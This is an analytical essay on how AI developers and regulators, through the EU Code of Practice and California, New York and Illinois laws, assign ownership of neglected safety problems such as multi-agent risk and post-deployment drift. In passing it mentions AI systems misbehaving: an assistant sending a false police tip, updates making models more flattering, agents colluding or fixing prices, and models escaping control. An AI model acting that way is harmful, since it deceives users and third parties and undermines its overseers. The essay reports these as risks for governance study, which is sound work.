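No outside body controls a company's budget the way Congress controls the Pentagon's. When the Pentagon delayed giving USSOCOM its money, Congress passed two more laws. The senators who asked OpenAI about its 20 percent pledge received a letter, but they could not see how much computing power the company had or reserve any of it for one team. A board could do part of what Congress did, but directors usually depend on management for information and have a duty to keep the company in business.

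Companies also change much faster than the military. The Superalignment team lasted less time than the Pentagon took to fill the post of assistant secretary for special operations. Such a short-lived team can hardly build up the procedures and experienced staff that eventually protect a military command. Speed can also help. OpenAI announced new monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while the Pentagon can take longer than that to schedule a review. Reformers should therefore be more confident that a company can create an owner for a safety problem than that it will keep one.

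Competition also affects AI companies differently than militaries. Enemies eventually exploit a mission that a military neglects, as they did when they used mines against the US Navy. An AI company is more likely to lose ground by being cautious, because a rival can release a better model while it waits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this problem when he announced the August pause and called for tools to coordinate such slowdowns across companies and countries. A long pause at an AI developer might require rivals to agree, unlike the fixes that rescued military missions.

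Safety researchers have some bargaining power because they can leave for a competitor, while an Army officer who dislikes the Army's priorities can't join another country's army. Leike told the New Yorker that creating Superalignment had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Once researchers leave, however, they lose that bargaining power, and the colleagues who stay have fewer allies. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Such a move can leave a problem without an owner at one company while giving another company a capable researcher. That is better than the researcher leaving the field, but it doesn't make the first company's models safer.

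## Can laws and outside bodies give a neglected safety problem an owner?

Developers of the most capable models now face an EU code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois, some of which have yet to take effect. Each has some rule about how a company must organize its work on risk. Because a chief executive can dissolve a safety team but can't repeal a law, each could in principle give an orphan problem an owner whom executives can't easily remove. None goes as far as the Nunn-Cohen amendment, which gave special operations a commander and a budget.

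### An owner by European rules

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to giving a neglected safety problem an owner. It is voluntary, because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but Google and OpenAI have both signed it. The European Commission can enforce the Act from August 2, 2026, including by requesting information and recalling models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

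The code's chapter on safety and security deals with "systemic risk", roughly a danger that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU. Signatories must define who is responsible for managing it. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company can meet this requirement by filling four roles:

- Oversight belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
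- Ownership belongs to the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They give narrower duties to the managers below them.
- Support and monitoring belongs to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- Assurance, a check on whether the whole arrangement is adequate, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit.

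Management must also check whether these people get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. That rule would have been useful to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The head of product can be made responsible for a product's risks because she has the authority to change it. She also has a launch to deliver, and Holmström and Milgrom's theory suggests that the launch would get most of her effort, but the code pairs her with an executive who has no launch to deliver. OpenAI's arrangement since July 2026, with one vice president for both research and safety, would not fit this model by itself. The company could still give the monitoring role to somebody else or justify a different structure.

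The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. This improves on the Pentagon's 1983 order to fund special operations "adequately", which nobody had defined, but it sets no minimum. If a company gave three people responsibility for a risk, the EU's AI Office would have to decide whether three was enough. The AI Office can at least see each signatory's unredacted safety framework, which must describe who is responsible for what.

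### Which risks must a signatory assess?

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The leading developers already tested for weapons and cyber capabilities but had treated manipulation inconsistently, so the list probably makes the most difference for manipulation.

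Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code gives examples to consider, including risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentrated power. If a company concludes that one of these is systemic, it has to analyze the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable. But the company itself judges whether a risk is systemic. It can leave out a risk that isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, which might exclude job losses caused by a cheap, ordinary model.

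The code lists multi-agent risks, such as collusion, conflict and miscoordination with other AI systems, as possible sources of systemic risk, but does not include them among the risks that a company must always assess separately. Staff who study cyberattacks would therefore have to consider groups of agents, but a company could still have nobody responsible for price-fixing by sales agents.

The code is most specific about drift. If a new tool for a released model materially undermines the company's earlier argument that the model's risks are acceptable, the company must repeat its full risk assessment before it releases the tool. Further training or a change in how people use the model can also trigger a new assessment, although for a change in use the company only has to act within a "reasonable" time. For its most capable models, a company must also update its report to the AI Office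 every six months, with a few exceptions.

These duties apply only to systemic risks. An update that made a model more flattering to its users would probably not trigger a new assessment unless the company had already classified harm to mental health as a systemic risk.

The rules on incidents are broader. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15. These deadlines start only when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a reporting deadline would not have helped it find out sooner, even if the incident had been serious enough to count. However, signatories must also search police reports, news stories, social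 media and incident databases, and put enough resources into the process, which means they need someone to look for incidents.

### Three state laws about catastrophe

The American laws share much of their wording. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, but SB 315's main duties don't apply until 2028. Most of the requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

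All three laws center on "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

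This definition excludes most orphan problems. The harm must come from a single incident, so small harms from separate incidents don't count as a catastrophe, however many there are. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also doesn't count a fall in share value as damage, so a repeat of the 2010 flash crash would not qualify on its stock market losses alone.

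The laws also require much less than the EU's code about who owns a risk. In California, a company must publish and follow a framework that describes its "internal governance practices", but it doesn't have to put a particular person in charge. New York also requires companies to name three contacts, but their role is to receive the state's inquiries, not to take responsibility for the model. Illinois goes further by requiring an outside auditor to examine the senior staff in charge.

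The table shows how each set of rules treats the three problems most likely to lack an owner. "General wording" means a rule could cover the problem without mentioning it.

| Rules | Who must be responsible | Multi-agent risk | Post-deployment drift | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Named roles, with appropriate resources | Named, but only as a source of other risks | Named | Manipulation named as a risk; several others named as examples |
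| California SB 53 | Not specified | General wording, if agents could cause a listed catastrophe | Named for "substantially modified" models; general wording for other changes | Absent |
| New York RAISE Act | Three contacts for inquiries | As in California | As in California | Absent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Senior staff, whom an auditor assesses | As in California | As in California | Absent |

The entries on drift rest on a generous reading of the state laws. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. A company could reasonably conclude that adding a new tool does not modify the model itself.

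### Do the laws only help teams that already exist?

A law centered on catastrophe could strengthen the teams that test for weapons and cyberattacks and still leave orphan problems without an owner. The California and New York laws both include a finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. They may have wanted their rivals to meet the same standard, but their support also suggests that the bill required little they weren't already doing, apart from the audits.

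OpenAI has often reorganized its safety teams, so strengthening existing teams is still useful. New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a published promise to test for biological weapons should be harder to abandon quietly. The company can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

More worryingly, the laws could draw effort away from orphan problems. A safety team in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and will usually have to summarize its assessments of internal use every three months. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, both duties add measured work, and unless the company hires more people, its unmeasured work is likely to suffer. Most of the duties are too new for anyone to know whether this is happening.

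On this evidence, the worry is justified for the state laws, which do little about societal harm or about agents from different companies. It is less justified for the EU's code, which requires signatories to reassess a model before making certain changes. OpenAI and Anthropic had not promised to do this after their failures with drift.

The part of the code that leaves companies to identify further risks is harder to judge. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. If those summaries start to name risks beyond the required four, the code will have helped give some orphan problems an owner. Voluntary disclosure has been discouraging, since only one of thirteen large listed developers had mentioned multi-agent risk in its public documents.

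Other laws may cover some of what these leave out. Most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish child protection plans. Like the lawsuits over youth safety, these measures mostly deal with harms that have identifiable victims.

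### Would a mandate produce anything but paperwork?

A company could comply with many of these rules by writing good documents. It could name a responsible executive and describe her duties at length, but give her no staff. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The Pentagon also relied on documents to satisfy the mine warfare law, certifying every year that its own spending was adequate.

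The Illinois audits are the best reply to this objection. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which relied on what companies reported about themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a detailed assessment of the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Latham & Watkins tells developers in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) to expect auditors to check whether those people have enough authority and resources, which is close to checking whether the risk has an owner.

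The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. If the audit found that the person in charge of safety had never been able to stop anything, the company would be embarrassed, and outsiders would get information that now comes mainly from former employees. Steve Wimmer, an adviser who supported the law, said it "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

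Early audits may be less reliable than "verifiable" suggests. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although payment can't depend on the result and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience with audits. The audits also only check compliance with a law about catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass every year without assigning anyone to study emotional dependence or AI agents that fix prices.

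The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". Bad publicity, or the risk that investors and customers will ask about a critical audit, probably matters more than the fines.

### Who updates the list?

A list of dangers in a law can go out of date while companies continue to comply with it. The rules differ in how easily officials can revise them. New York's new oversight office can add reporting requirements, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law. California's Department of Technology must review several definitions of which models and companies the law covers every year, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. California could therefore keep regulating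 the right companies for an outdated set of dangers.

The EU's code is more flexible because companies have to look for risks beyond the required four. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter also recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. A fixed list does have one advantage, which is that OpenAI can't remove manipulation from the code it signed the way it could drop persuasion from its own framework.

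Somebody still has to notice when the list needs to change. In a July 2025 statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the code, the drafters warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for regulation. They praised the staff but said there were too few of them and that urgent deadlines took up their time. By this account, the regulator also had an orphan mission, for much the same reasons as a developer. The drafters proposed a dedicated foresight unit and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Commission may have since acted on this advice.

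New York's office should at least have a steady income, because large developers must pay its running costs. That resembles a protected budget, but the money belongs to the regulator and can't fund a safety team inside a company.

### Could an outside body own the problem?

A problem might not need an owner inside each company if an outside organization could take it on. Several kinds of organization already do some of this work, with varying access to the models and data.

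Government institutes have the most technical skill. The UK AI Security Institute has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, helped by fast recruitment and pay that is unusually high for government. It tests developers' models, but it has no regulation to enforce, so it can't compel a company to provide a model, delay a launch or change how a model is trained. It is well placed to study multi-agent risk because it could test competing companies' agents together if the companies agreed. It has already encountered this risk by accident in its tests of Anthropic's agents.

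Philanthropic funders can support work that no product team would pay for, as the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners are doing for multi-agent safety. But a grant doesn't give researchers access to a company's records or require developers to use the results, and the work may stop when the grant ends. Google DeepMind is helping to fund the multi-agent work, which might make it easier for researchers to get help from that company, but not from its competitors.

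The EU's code could help academic groups more than a grant would. Companies that sign it must generally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They can't punish evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This access would help researchers test whether agents collude. It would be less useful for studying drift in long conversations, because it doesn't include users' chats. Each company also sets the criteria for choosing its evaluators, and the evaluators can't order it to fix a problem.

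Industry bodies can bring competitors together. The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded in 2023, publishes technical guidance that its members can update faster than a legislature could amend a law. It could also organize joint tests of different companies' agents, though antitrust concerns might make this difficult. But it relies on support from the members it would need to criticize, and it can't force them to adopt its advice.

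An outside body can therefore take responsibility for researching or measuring a problem more easily than for fixing it. The main exception is a regulator such as the European Commission, which can restrict or recall a model, though the developer's own staff would still have to retrain it.

### Gaps that researchers have identified

Researchers broadly agree that responsibility for AI agents is spread across many parties. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. A companion report on agents divides responsibility among developers, the businesses that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them alone can make agents reliable and secure.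 It lists multi-agent stability as one of ten principles for managing agents, but finds that practice in this area is less mature than in others.

The consensus also made "societal resilience" a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control. Societal resilience means preparing society for failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. This is a sensible response to the growing number of incidents, but it moves some of the work to hospitals, schools and governments, which may not have assigned it to anyone either.

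Bengio and colleagues also observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. This suggests that more research will not be enough to fix orphan missions. A university could design an excellent test for drift, but a developer would still have to run it before switching on a new tool.

The Oxford-led paper *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems that scientists don't yet know how to solve, cases where people agree on what to do but fail to do it, and conflicts between AI practice and established risk management. Multi-agent risk seems to be mostly an unsolved scientific problem, since nobody has a settled way to test agents from many companies together. Not repeating a known test after a model changes is closer to a failure to act,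 and a legal duty is more likely to help with that.

Ziosi and colleagues also aim to identify who is best placed to address each problem, from developers and regulators to standards bodies and outside evaluators. That could help a funder or regulator decide where to start, but it does not oblige anyone to do the work. To keep the paper's scope manageable, the researchers leave out monitoring, review and reporting, the stages at which drift would usually be noticed, though they say they may cover these in a later version.
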